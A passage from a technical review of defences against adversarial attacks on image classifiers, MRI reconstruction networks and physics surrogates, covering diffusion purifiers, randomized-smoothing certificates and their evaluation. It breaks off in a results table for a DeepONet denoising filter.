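PurSAMERE still estimates R from four noise draws at each step, but Hoang and colleagues fixed the random seeds and gave them to the attacker. The purifier therefore always gives the same output for the same input. A failed attack will fail again if repeated unchanged, so worst-of-N accuracy equals single-run accuracy. This is an advantage over DiffPure-style purifiers, which lose much of their robustness once the attacker knows the random draws.

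It is much less clear whether PurSAMERE resists a strong attack. The BPDA attack used to test it ran the real purifier forwards but calculated gradients as if the purifier's output equalled its input. That assumption is poor when the purifier can move an image further than the attack did, and adding more steps doesn't help if every step uses the wrong gradient. In the *ADBM* tests, DiffPure's accuracy against an attack using full gradients was little more than half its accuracy against BPDA.

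The comparisons with other purifiers have the same problem. Hoang and colleagues compare their 69.08% with 39.16%, the best result they list from Liu's team, and label both as BPDA. But *AMRM-Pure* describes the Liu team's method as an exact gradient calculation. The scores taken from *ADBM* also came from full gradients, and the table lists one of them as 53.5% when the original is 49.6%.

A full-gradient attack on PurSAMERE would take a lot of computation. The method works through 232 noise levels, with two gradients at each level and four noise draws per gradient, so one purification needs 1,856 forward and backward passes through the network. PurSAMERE also isn't a drop-in addition to an existing predictor, because the team retrained the classifier on a mixture of ordinary and purified images.

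### Predicting hidden patches

A masked autoencoder divides an image into patches, hides some of them and predicts the hidden ones from the rest. Its attention weights determine how much each visible patch contributes to a prediction. When a hidden patch contains a hole in a roll of tape, for example, most of the weight goes to a similar hole elsewhere in the image. *AMRM-Pure* reports that small perturbations shift this weight to unrelated patches and make the predictions much worse.

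Their purifier uses the error in the predicted patches as a measure of plausibility. It repeatedly changes every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that lowers this error, rather than pasting the predicted patches into the image. This is essentially PGD with the opposite aim. The team tried it with an ordinary masked autoencoder and with MaskDiT, a diffusion model trained on masked images, and also fine-tuned both models on attacked images.

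The main attack used 200 PGD steps and 20 EOT samples on 512 images, with results averaged over five random seeds. *ADBM* used the same attack settings and sample size, so these CIFAR-10 scores can go side by side. All are for a WideResNet-70-16 classifier:

| Purifier | Tested in | Trained on attacked images | Standard accuracy | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
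| Diff+ScoreOpt | *ADBM* | No | 91.41% | 13.28% | 28.91% |
| DiffPure | *ADBM* | No | 92.5% | 42.2% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | *ADBM* | Yes | 91.9% | 47.7% | 63.3% |
| AMRM-Pure, masked autoencoder | *AMRM-Pure* | No | 89.66% | 42.21% | 56.77% |
| AMRM-Pure, MaskDiT | *AMRM-Pure* | No | 94.91% | 52.07% | 66.55% |
| AMRM-Pure, MaskDiT, fine-tuned | *AMRM-Pure* | Yes | 93.85% | 63.94% | 75.50% |

ADBM is a diffusion model retrained to turn noised attacked images into clean ones. The MaskDiT version of AMRM-Pure beats DiffPure by 10 points at 8/255 without being trained on attacks. Some of that gain could come from MaskDiT being a better model, so the team also tested MaskDiT with DiffPure's method of adding noise and then removing it. With a smaller classifier, robust accuracy was 42.99% with DiffPure's method and 50.57% with optimisation. This comparison is the best evidence among the three purifiers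 that optimising the input helps, since the model, budget and type of attack were the same.

It depends on the attack being equally effective against both methods, though. AMRM-Pure uses only the sign of each gradient, and the derivative of a sign is zero almost everywhere, so the exact gradient through such a step is the same as if the output equalled the input. The paper reports using exact gradients but doesn't explain how the attack dealt with this. The attack must have used a more useful gradient, because the four versions scored 23 to 38 points lower than they did under BPDA.

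The fine-tuned result is also sensitive to the time-step setting. With the smaller classifier, robust accuracy was 51.34% at a setting of 20, 62.13% at 25 and 58.22% at 30. The 11-point jump between neighbouring settings makes the best score hard to rely on. The paper also reports that the purifier beat adversarial training by 75.83% to 63.35% under AutoAttack, but under PGD the same purifier scored 62.13%, about level with the adversarially trained network.

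On ImageNet at 4/255, the MaskDiT version scored 32.29% and the fine-tuned one 36.87%, compared with 30.15% for DiffPure. The MaskDiT version took 32.85 seconds to purify a batch of 32 CIFAR-10 images, while DiffPure took 12.39 seconds.

Predicting hidden values from their neighbours may suit some physical data. For example, a masked model could detect the altered heat-flux values in the reactor study because they didn't fit the values next to them.

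## Purification with a mathematical guarantee

Testing a classifier with attacks gives an upper limit on its robust accuracy, which a better attack may lower. Randomized smoothing gives a lower limit. It runs the classifier on thousands of noisy copies of an input, takes the most common answer, and proves that no change to the input below a certain size can alter that answer. The DiffPure retests also used majority voting, but without such a proof.

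### The radius and where it comes from

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value and classify the result. Suppose the most common label has a probability p above one half. The answer then stays the same for every change to the input whose L2 length is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

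Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.32. Increasing p to 0.99 increases the radius to 0.58.

The noisy copies of an image form a cloud, and the noisy copies of the attacked image form an identical cloud shifted by the perturbation. If the classifier labels 90% of the first cloud "cat", the worst case for the defender is that the other 10% lies entirely on the side facing the second cloud, behind a flat boundary 1.28σ from the first centre. Even then, most of the second cloud is still labelled "cat" until the shift reaches 1.28σ and its centre crosses the boundary. Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from σ and the vote shares alone, because this worst-case classifier would change its answer just beyond that radius.

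The theorem holds for any classifier, including a random one or one that contains a purifier. It applies even to DiffPure, which begins by rescaling the image and adding Gaussian noise. But at DiffPure's CIFAR-10 setting, an 8/255 attack can put the noise distributions around the clean and attacked images about ten standard deviations apart, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee against attacks of that size.

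### A diffusion model as the denoiser

Ordinary classifiers do badly on very noisy images, which makes p small. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifier on noisy images and reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at radius 0.5. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a guaranteed radius at least that large. In 2020, Salman and colleagues introduced denoised smoothing, which puts a denoiser in front of an existing classifier, but they had to train the denoiser specially.

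In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a public diffusion model instead. They found the step at which the model's noise matches σ, rescaled the noisy image to match that step, ran the denoising network once and classified the result. They repeated this 10,000 times per image on ImageNet and 100,000 times on CIFAR-10. The vote count gives a statistical lower bound on p, and hence a radius.

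On 1,000 ImageNet images, 71.1% had a certified radius of at least 0.5, against 57% for the best earlier method. The scores depend heavily on the noise level:

| σ | Standard accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

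The zeros come from the sample size. Even if all 10,000 votes agree, they only show that p is at least 0.9993 at the customary 99.9% confidence, so the radius can't exceed about 3.2σ.

A single denoising step worked better than the usual random multi-step process, which tends to add false details. A deterministic multi-step sampler worked better than both. With σ = 0.5, it raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 64.0% to 73.0%, but it needed 35 network evaluations per noisy copy instead of one. *DensePure* (2022) denoises each noisy copy repeatedly and takes a vote among the results, which also raised certified accuracy.

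On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of images at an L2 radius of 0.5 after fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images. DiffAttack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 64.06% at the same radius. The classifiers differ, but DiffPure's score is an upper bound on its robust accuracy, while the certified score is a lower bound. The guarantee therefore seems to sacrifice little robustness at this small radius, though certification takes 100,000 runs per image.

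### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The highest recent certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 appears to be 74%, with a standard accuracy of 79%. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) reported it in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, after training the classifier on noise chosen to cause especially harmful denoising errors. They tested only 100 images, so the standard error is about 4 points and the lead over 71.1% could be due to chance. They also used a different classifier and more noise. When they reran the Carlini method with a fine-tuned classifier, it scored 68%.

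No single noise level suits every image, because more noise allows a larger radius but destroys more detail. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) train a second network to choose the noise level, σ, for each input, and certify that choice too. On ImageNet, their method reached a certified accuracy of 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at radius 2. In their tests, the Carlini method with σ fixed at 0.5 reached 64.4% and 0%, so choosing σ for each input lowered accuracy somewhat at the smaller radius but made certification possible at the larger one.

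In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained one network to both denoise and classify. They report that it beat the Carlini method at every ImageNet radius they tested, by 5.3% on average, with about 1/85 of the computation.

### A small radius and a large benchmark budget

The 8/255 benchmark on CIFAR-10 allows changes with an L2 length of up to 1.74, well above the radius of 0.5 in the headline result. An ImageNet image has 150,528 values at the usual resolution, so changing each by 4/255 gives a length of about 6.1, twelve times that radius. A change of length 0.5 spread evenly across the image alters each value by only about a third of one colour step.

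Certified accuracy at 0.5 counts the images that are safe from every attack within a small budget, while robust accuracy at 4/255 counts those that survived particular attacks within a much larger one. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports L-infinity attack scores alongside L2 certificates of the same numerical size, and warns that the certificates don't cover all of those attacks.

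A large enough L2 radius covers an L-infinity budget, so any CIFAR-10 image certified at radius 1.75 is safe from every L-infinity attack at 8/255. Sun and colleagues certified 8.83% of images at that radius, compared with the 42% to 51% that DiffPure kept in most single-run retests. On ImageNet, certifying the 4/255 budget with 10,000 samples would require a noise level σ of at least 1.9, almost twice the highest that Carlini and colleagues tried.

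### Why a stronger attack cannot undo the guarantee

The retests lowered DiffPure's scores by finding perturbations that earlier attacks had missed. A retest can't do this inside a certified radius, because the proof covers every perturbation there. The proof doesn't use gradients, so a faulty gradient can't inflate the result.

The guarantee applies only to the vote, so a laboratory that purifies each input once doesn't have it. It also requires that the attacker not know the noise draws in advance. At the customary confidence level, sampling error has up to a 0.1% chance per input of making the radius too large. The certificate shows only that the answer is stable, and a wrong answer can also be stable.

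The radius is still useful when the received input may already have been altered. If the alteration is smaller than the radius around the received input, the original input would have produced the same answer.

Kassis and colleagues set certified purifiers aside because their guarantees cover only small L2 changes, need thousands of samples and do not cover imperceptible changes beyond the certified radius. The last point is correct. Adding one colour step to every value of an ImageNet image is invisible, yet the change has an L2 length of 1.52, and Carlini and colleagues certified only about 38% of images at roughly that radius.

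An image outside the certified set may still resist attack, but this hasn't been proven. Later attacks won't lower the certified accuracy, whereas DiffPure's 70.64% stood for about a year before stronger attacks lowered it. The radius also allows larger changes to each value when an attacker can alter only a few. A radius of 0.5, for example, is enough to change one colour value by half its full range.

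### The price of the votes

Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy CIFAR-10 images per second, so certifying one image with 100,000 samples takes about two minutes. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with Cohen's method takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, and Lei and colleagues needed 52 minutes to certify one image with DensePure. A prediction without a certificate can use far fewer samples, often about 100. The smoothed classifier gives no answer if the vote among the samples is too close.

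Several newer methods are designed to avoid most of the sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) treats the network as linear near each input and reports certification nearly ten times as fast. RRISE trains another network to predict the vote shares. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes certificates that need less computation but have only marginal guarantees. These hold on average over inputs rather than for each one, which is a significant weakness when an attacker can choose which inputs to target.

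Smoothing also lowers standard accuracy. The ImageNet classifier used by Carlini and colleagues is 88.6% accurate on its own, and smoothing reduced this to 82.8% at the lowest noise level and 60.0% at the highest.

### Median smoothing for numerical outputs

Numerical predictions have no most common label, so the natural substitute is to average the noisy predictions. However, the standard bound on an average depends on the full range of possible outputs. Suppose a surrogate predicts a pressure drop that could be between 0 and 1,200 pascals, and its average over the noisy copies is 600. If the input changes by 1.28σ, the bound guarantees only that the average stays between 120 and 1,080, even if every noisy prediction was close to 600.

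Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, replaced the average with the median. For any change of L2 length less than ε, the new median lies between two percentiles of the original noisy predictions:

Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ).

With σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.32, these are the 10th and 90th percentiles. If they are 580 and 625 pascals in the pressure example, no input change of length ε can move the median outside that interval. The bound is narrow when the noisy predictions are close together, and it holds even if the possible outputs are unbounded.

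Chiang and colleagues used this to certify the positions of boxes that an object detector draws around things in photographs. They took 2,000 samples per image and allowed changes of length 0.36. Smoothing lowered average precision, a score that penalises both missed and false detections, from 48.66% to 31.93%, and the certified lower bound on that score was 4.21%. In a nearly identical test without a denoiser, the smoothed score was 9.49% and the certified bound was 0.44%. An attack on the smoothed detector reduced the share of objects found by only 1.1%, which suggests that the bound is loose, although the attack was short and averaged five noise samples per gradient.

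Averages can do better with more information. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, use the variance C of the noisy predictions to show that the average moves by less than a tolerance τ for any change shorter than

R = σ · √ln(1 + τ²/C).

If the noisy pressure predictions have a standard deviation of 18 pascals, an input change of 1.28σ can move their average by at most about 37 pascals. Also measuring the gradient of the average tightens this bound. In a test that predicted the rotation angle of handwritten digits, the gradient version certified larger radii than an earlier method.

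Another advantage of averaging is that if every predicted field of an incompressible flow conserves mass, so does their average. Taking the median separately at each point can produce a field that does not conserve mass.

### What the bound would mean for a scientific prediction

A certified interval limits how far an attacker can move a prediction, but it doesn't limit the prediction's error. Even a perfect surrogate should have a wide interval where the physics is sensitive, and a narrow interval there could mean that the model fails to capture something important. Smoothing doesn't necessarily reduce sensitivity. For a linear predictor, the smoothed median is the same as the original prediction, and the interval shows the largest change an attacker could already cause without smoothing.

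Nobody appears to have published a certificate of this kind for a physics surrogate or a weather model. The closest applications are *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024), which bounds forecasts of where pedestrians will walk, and *Stochastic BIQA* (2024), which applies median smoothing to image-quality scores. *Beyond Classification* (2025) tests diffusion denoised smoothing under attack on tasks including estimating depth from photographs.

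One attack on a scientific model changes a reactor's inlet velocity from 4.0 to 4.77 metres per second, a shift of nearly three standard deviations in one input. For the interval between the 2nd and 98th percentiles to cover that shift, the noise level σ would have to be about 1.4 times the velocity's standard deviation. A denoiser couldn't recover the true velocity from that much noise, so the interval would span much of the model's range of predictions.

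The GenCast attack's small changes to five million values have a combined length of about 5.6 standard deviations of the background error. For the guarantee to cover this attack with the same percentiles, every value would need independent noise 2.8 times as large as the normal background error. Neighbouring weather values are closely related, so a denoiser might remove much of it. But each certified forecast would still take thousands of model runs, and the denoiser would have to preserve the small differences from which real storms develop.

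## Purifying MRI scans before reconstruction

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) provides the clearest test so far of a diffusion purifier on a numerical task. *Robust Physics-based Deep MRI Reconstruction Via Diffusion Purification* (Alkhouri, Liang and colleagues, 2023) placed one in front of a network that rebuilds scans from incomplete measurements. An attack raised the network's typical pixel error from 2.3% to 5.8% of the brightest value, and adding the purifier reduced the error under attack to 2.2%. But the attack did not account for the purifier, and average pixel error can miss the loss of a small lesion.

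### From frequencies to an image

An MRI scanner's receiver coils measure spatial frequencies rather than pixels. These are striped wave patterns that add up to the image. Low frequencies describe broad shapes, and high frequencies describe edges and fine detail. The grid of measurements is called k-space. If the scanner fills the whole grid, an inverse Fourier transform turns it into an image.

Filling the grid is slow, so scanners often skip part of it. The measurements are then

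y = Ax + noise,

where x is the image and A is a Fourier transform followed by a mask that deletes the skipped frequencies. The study kept 25% of the grid, which is known as 4x acceleration. Setting the skipped frequencies to zero and transforming back gives the aliased image, Aᴴy, in which the anatomy looks blurred or overlaps with ghost copies of itself.

MoDL, short for model-based reconstruction using deep learned priors, starts from the aliased image and repeats two steps:

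1. A denoising network cleans the current image to produce an estimate z.
2. A data-consistency step finds the image x that minimises ‖Ax − y‖² + λ‖x − z‖², which balances the measurements against the network's estimate.

Alkhouri and colleagues used six rounds and λ = 1. With a single coil, the second step would then average the measurement and the network's value at each measured frequency, and take the skipped frequencies from the network alone.

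### How a small change becomes false structure

Suppose two knees are identical except that one has a torn meniscus, a cartilage pad in the joint. Their images differ by 1 unit, but most of the difference lies in frequencies the scanner skips, so their measurements differ by only 0.05. A network that reconstructs both knees correctly must turn a change of 0.05 in its input into a change of 1 in its output. An attacker who adds that difference to the healthy knee's measurements makes the tear appear in the reconstruction. No purifier could remove this change without also removing real tears.

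*Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck, 2026) cites theorems showing that better performance can increase the probability of false structure. Using several coils helps, because each measures the body from a different position, but it doesn't remove the problem.

Because data consistency keeps the output close to the received values at the measured frequencies, an attack mostly distorts the skipped ones, according to *Training-Free Adversarial Robustness in Computational MRI* (Saberi, Zhang and Akçakaya, 2025). The paper also describes a 2020 finding by Antun and colleagues that inputs drawn at random from a small region around a worst-case perturbation still produced failed reconstructions, so these failures don't require one exact perturbation.

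Buğday and colleagues attacked two other reconstruction networks, UNet and VarNet, trying to insert a short white line into the centre of brain and knee scans while leaving the rest unchanged. The attack changed the aliased images by 1% to 2% on average, but changed the reconstructions by 10% to 76%, depending on the network and the type of scan. A line covers little of the image, so the largest changes must include a lot of unintended distortion.

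Attacks can also target the regions of a scan that a doctor needs for diagnosis. Baumgartner (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations*, did this with k-space noise and small rotations and found that both could destroy diagnostic information. UNet and the more sophisticated VarNet were about equally sensitive to these attacks.

### PSNR and SSIM

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the brightest value in an image with the root-mean-square error:

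PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(brightest value ÷ root-mean-square error).

The unit is the decibel (dB), and higher is better. At 20 dB the typical error is 10% of the brightest value, and at 40 dB it is 1%. A gain of 6 dB halves the error.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images in small windows. For windows with means μ₁ and μ₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂², and covariance σ₁₂, it is

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)],

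where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

PSNR and SSIM can differ on how much an attack degrades a reconstruction. In an example from Han (2024), an attack on a brain scan lowered PSNR only from 31.5 to 28.9 dB, but SSIM fell from 0.93 to 0.60. Neither measure reliably detects false structure. Buğday and colleagues found that the scores of reliable reconstructions overlapped almost completely with those of reconstructions containing hallucinations.

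### Where the purifier sits

The purifier works on the aliased image before MoDL receives it. Like DiffPure, it adds noise and then removes it, using an existing diffusion model that had learned from knee scans. Unlike DiffPure, it pulls the image back towards the received measurements after every denoising step:

z ← z + Aᴴ(y − Az).

With one coil, this resets every measured frequency to exactly the value received, including any perturbation. The purifier would then leave the attack in place and change only the estimate of the skipped frequencies. With 15 coils, as in the study, the reset is less exact but still pulls the result towards the attacked values.

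This may be enough to stop an attack on MoDL, because the perturbation is tiny and does most of its harm when MoDL turns it into larger errors in the skipped frequencies. However, similar guidance towards the attacked input made the image purifier GDMP easier to break.

Alkhouri and colleagues then fine-tuned MoDL, so their defence changes the predictor, unlike DiffPure. They added random noise to the measurements of 3,000 scans, purified them, and trained MoDL to recover the fully sampled images. Because this needed no attacked examples, it took much less computation than adversarial training.

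Fine-tuning may also correct a mismatch in the design. The published algorithm gives MoDL's data-consistency step the purified image in place of the aliased image, Aᴴy. The aliased image has zeros at the skipped frequencies, but the purifier fills them in. With one coil and λ = 1, the step as written adds the purifier's value to the network's value at each of these frequencies, which counts that content roughly twice.

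### Choosing the noise level

Nie and colleagues found DiffPure's noise level by trial and error. Alkhouri and colleagues instead took 20 scans, made attacked versions, and added increasing noise to both sets. At each noise level, they calculated the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity of images within each set with their similarity across the sets. They chose step 150 of 500, the lowest level at which the discrepancy was about zero. PSNR measured against the true images was also highest at step 150, and more noise made the reconstructions worse.

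At that step, the paper's formula gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.24. The attacks changed each measurement by at most 0.002 or 0.004.

The selection method requires examples of the attack, so a hospital would have to guess the attack's type and size in advance. A discrepancy near zero doesn't prove that noise has hidden the perturbation, because the measure also approaches zero when noise makes every pair of images look dissimilar. The PSNR check is better evidence for step 150, although it requires the true images.

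The paper extends DiffPure's theorem from collections of images to a single scan. If δ is the perturbation and σ(t) the noise level at time t, the divergence between the noised clean scan and the noised attacked scan is

‖Aᴴδ‖² / [2(σ²(t) − σ²(0))].

It falls as noise increases but never reaches zero. The theorem covers only the noising stage. The denoising stage reintroduces the attacked measurements at every step, and Alkhouri and colleagues leave its stability to future work.

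### Scores under attack

The tests used 64 images, each cropped to 320 by 320 pixels, from fastMRI, a public collection of knee and brain scans. The main attack was PGD with 30 steps. The attack's L-infinity budget is listed as 0.004 in the paper's setup section but as 0.002 in the text accompanying the results.

One of the two rival defences was adversarial training, which *On the Robustness of deep learning-based MRI Reconstruction to image transformations* (2022) had already applied to MRI. The other was randomized smoothing, which here means averaging MoDL's output over ten noisy copies of the input, without a certificate. The paper reports changes relative to ordinary MoDL, and adding them to MoDL's scores gives these results (PSNR in dB, then SSIM):

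| System | Knee, clean | Knee, PGD | Brain, clean | Brain, PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MoDL alone | 32.74 / 0.921 | 24.78 / 0.769 | 33.11 / 0.918 | 25.18 / 0.774 |
| Randomized smoothing | 32.62 / 0.915 | 26.40 / 0.803 | 32.87 / 0.916 | 25.95 / 0.802 |
| Adversarial training | 32.22 / 0.913 | 30.40 / 0.862 | 31.67 / 0.917 | 29.74 / 0.862 |
| Purifier and fine-tuned MoDL | 33.55 / 0.932 | 33.25 / 0.917 | 33.88 / 0.938 | 32.74 / 0.905 |

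The purifier had the best score in every column. On attacked knee scans, its typical error was 2.2% of the brightest value, compared with 3.0% for adversarial training and 4.8% for randomized smoothing. The brain result is notable because the diffusion model was trained only on knee scans, although MoDL was fine-tuned on brain scans. Scores were similar under a momentum-based attack from the AutoAttack paper, at 33.20 dB for purified knee scans and 33.34 dB for purified brain scans.

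Under PGD attacks, the purifier without fine-tuning did only slightly better than adversarial training. The full system beat adversarial training by nearly 3 dB on knee scans, so fine-tuning probably contributed most of that lead.

The PGD attack reduced MoDL's knee score by 8 dB, whereas Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.01 reduced it by only 1.1 dB, even though the noise was much larger per value than the attack was allowed to be. The linear example showed the same contrast between random and coordinated changes.

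### What the attacker knew

The scores in the table appear to come from purifier-blind attacks. Alkhouri and colleagues describe attacks through both the purifier and MoDL as an additional case, with results reported only in a graph for different budgets. PSNR was slightly lower under these attacks than under the purifier-blind attack, but the purifier still ranked first.

That result is weaker than it looks, because the attack calculated gradients with Nie's method, whose errors had inflated DiffPure's early scores. The MRI paper also doesn't mention averaging gradients over several purifications, although its purifier samples new noise at every step.

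Another reason to expect a stronger attack to do better is that Han's study found full diffusion reconstructions to be vulnerable to worst-case perturbations, and a denoising process that repeatedly uses the measurements is a shortened diffusion reconstruction. Some of the perturbations in that study also transferred from one type of network to another.

The comparison with adversarial training may also be uneven. The paper doesn't say which network's gradients were used to attack the adversarially trained network. If they were that network's own, the attacker knew the whole defence, as in the LoRID comparison.

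The results do support the narrower claim that purification neutralises perturbations built against MoDL alone. This still has some value in a hospital, because patient movement, faulty hardware and electrical interference aren't designed to defeat a purifier. Saberi and colleagues consider deliberate tampering unlikely in closed MRI systems and treat attacks mainly as a way to study worst-case failures.

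### Changes in how the scanner samples

MoDL can also fail when the scanner skips a different set of frequencies from the one used in training. Alkhouri and colleagues trained it at 4x acceleration and tested it at 2x to 8x. All the systems did best at 4x. At 2x, which provides twice as many measurements as 4x, the purified system scored nearly 30 dB, a typical error of just over 3%, while the others scored 21 dB or less, a typical error of about 9% or more.

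Another test moved some of the high-frequency measurements while keeping the total number the same. Every system did worse as more measurements were moved, but the purified system always did best. These tests don't depend on the strength of an attack, so they are more convincing than the adversarial scores. The purified system probably did better because the purifier fills in the skipped frequencies using the mask actually in use, which gives MoDL a more familiar image. All the tests used six MoDL rounds, so the study doesn't show whether purification helps when that number changes.

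### The cost on clean scans

Purification raised average PSNR on clean scans by 0.81 dB for knees and 0.77 dB for brains, while adversarial training lowered it by 0.52 and 1.44 dB. The gain from purification may be surprising, since it lowers the standard accuracy of image classifiers and leaves photographs further from their originals.

MoDL's error on a clean scan comes largely from missing frequencies, and a diffusion model trained on complete scans can supply useful information about them. Fine-tuning on 3,000 scans may also have helped, and the study has no control in which MoDL received the same extra training without purification, so the gain can't be credited to the purifier alone. A physics surrogate that receives complete and accurate inputs has no missing information for a purifier to supply.

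PSNR averages error over the whole image, so it can also improve when purification erases a lesion. Suppose a lesion covers 10 by 10 pixels and differs from its surroundings by 20% of the brightest value. Erasing it adds 100 × 0.2² / 102,400, or about 0.00004, to the mean squared error. That would lower the PSNR of a purified knee scan from 33.55 to about 33.2 dB, which is still better than MoDL's 32.74 dB on clean scans.

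Generative models can erase lesions in this way, and some diagnostic methods depend on it. Li, Zhuang and colleagues describe anomaly detectors that use a generative model trained to rebuild normal anatomy. Differences between the scan and the rebuilt version then point to possible disease. The MRI purifier is partly protected against erasing lesions because it keeps returning to the measurements. But the measurements would give little protection to a small lesion that shows up mainly in skipped frequencies, and the diffusion model might replace it with healthy tissue.

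The study reports no scores for lesions and no readings by radiologists. A direct test would add small features of known size to clean scans and measure how much of each survives purification. In *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*, Calivá, Cheng and colleagues did something similar to train a reconstruction network. They used attacks to find small synthetic features that the network reproduced poorly.

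Purification also takes time. Each of the 150 denoising steps needs at least one further correction step, so a scan requires at least 300 runs of the diffusion network, compared with six runs of MoDL's own denoiser.

### A successor that needs no retraining

No independent retest of this purifier appears to have been published. The closest successor is the method of Saberi and colleagues, which they revised for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It needs no diffusion model and leaves the reconstruction network unchanged:

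1. Reconstruct an image from the received measurements.
2. Simulate new scans of that image, each skipping a different set of frequencies.
3. Reconstruct those scans and compare the results with the original measurements.
4. Adjust the input, within a small limit, to reduce the disagreement.

An ordinary scan should give consistent results whichever frequencies the simulated scanner skips. An attack distorts the frequencies that the real scanner skipped. The simulated scans use some of these as inputs, so the error spreads and the results no longer match the measurements.

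Saberi and colleagues report that the method greatly reduces the effect of attacks without harming clean scans, even if the user doesn't know the attack's size or type. In their example images, adversarial training left some blurring, while SMUG, which applies smoothing inside the reconstruction network, failed to remove the attack. They also simulated weak electrical spikes that corrupt a few k-space values. Strong spikes produce visible stripes called herringbone artefacts, but weaker ones can cause errors in a network's output without being obvious in the raw data.

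They say that the method withstands attackers who know how it works. As with TARO and other purifiers that contain an optimiser, this claim depends on whether the attack followed gradients through the whole search. Consistent reconstructions can also be wrong. If an attack produced a realistic false tear, the simulated scans would contain the tear too, and the network might rebuild it every time. The targeted attack by Buğday and colleagues would be a good test of this.

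### Purifying images for diagnosis

Purification before diagnosis is less demanding than purification before reconstruction, because the output is a label and not an image. *Purifying medical images with generative adversarial networks* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2026) introduced AdvPurify-GAN, which cleans medical images before a classifier diagnoses them. A generative adversarial network consists of a generator that produces images and a second network that is trained to distinguish them from real ones. If the classifier still recognises a tumour, the purifier can change the tumour's texture without affecting the purifier's score, but a radiologist reading a reconstructed image may need that texture.

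AdvPurify-GAN did well compared with adversarial training and other purifiers under what its designers call standard attacks. That doesn't establish how it would do under an adaptive attack, and earlier generative purifiers did badly under those.

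## A denoising layer inside a neural operator

*Beyond Uniform Sampling* describes a surrogate with a built-in cleaning filter that trains together with the predictor. Samrendra Roy, Souvik Chakraborty and Syed Bahauddin Alam, who also worked on the reactor study, combined this filter with training data chosen by attacking the model. On a simple flow equation, error under attack fell from 12.15% to 0.83%. But the attack was very limited, and a model scores better on the error measure by following an altered input than by cleaning it.

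### The filter

The surrogate is a DeepONet, a neural operator made of two networks. One encodes the input function, the other encodes the position where the user wants a prediction, and the model multiplies and adds their outputs. The filter sits in front of the first network. It receives the input u as a list of 64 values and passes on

ũ = w · D(u) + (1 − w) · u.

D is a small network that compresses the 64 values to 32 and then expands them back to 64. The team expected this bottleneck to keep the main physical patterns and lose the fine detail of an attack. The blend weight w is between 0 and 1 and is learned in training.

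The filter is trained together with the rest of the surrogate solely to make accurate predictions, with no separate objective for removing noise. The team relates the filter to an earlier autoencoder purifier, but Hoang and colleagues describe that purifier as minimising the error in reconstructing the input.

DiffPure, the purifier of Nie and colleagues, can go in front of an existing predictor, whereas this filter works only with the surrogate it was trained with. But the filter needs very little computation, about 4,000 multiplications, while DiffPure runs a diffusion network 100 times. The filter also uses no random numbers, and anyone who attacks the surrogate through its inputs and outputs attacks the filter too.

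### Training data chosen by attack

Active learning lets the current model's weaknesses decide which training examples to add. The procedure is:

1. Simulate 50 smooth inputs and train the surrogate on them.
2. Search for perturbations that mislead the current surrogate on validation inputs.
3. Simulate 20 new inputs, some smooth and some perturbed at the weak points.
4. Retrain on all the data, and repeat from step 2 until there are 600 simulations.

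The simulator computes the correct solution for each perturbed input, so the surrogate learns how the physics responds to the change. Adversarial training on images keeps the original label for the perturbed input. Doing the same here would teach the surrogate to ignore changes that affect the solution.

Too many perturbed examples could make the surrogate worse on ordinary inputs. The "smooth-ratio safeguard" therefore sets a minimum share of smooth inputs in each batch of 20, starting at 40%. If clean error rises by more than 10% in a round, this minimum goes up by 10 percentage points, to at most 70%. If clean error falls by more than 10% and is below 5%, the minimum drops by 5 percentage points, to no less than 30%.

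The rule compares each round only with the one before, so it would miss a steady rise of 9% per round. The team did not run the procedure without the safeguard, so the safeguard's contribution is unknown.

### What the filter and the data contributed

The tests used Burgers' equation on a loop of 64 points. The surrogate predicts the velocity at time 1 from the velocity at time 0. Ordinary inputs are sums of four smooth waves. Error under attack measures how far the prediction is from a new simulation of the altered input.

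| Training data | Filter | Clean error | Error under attack | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smooth inputs | No | 3.27% | 12.15% | 15.42% |
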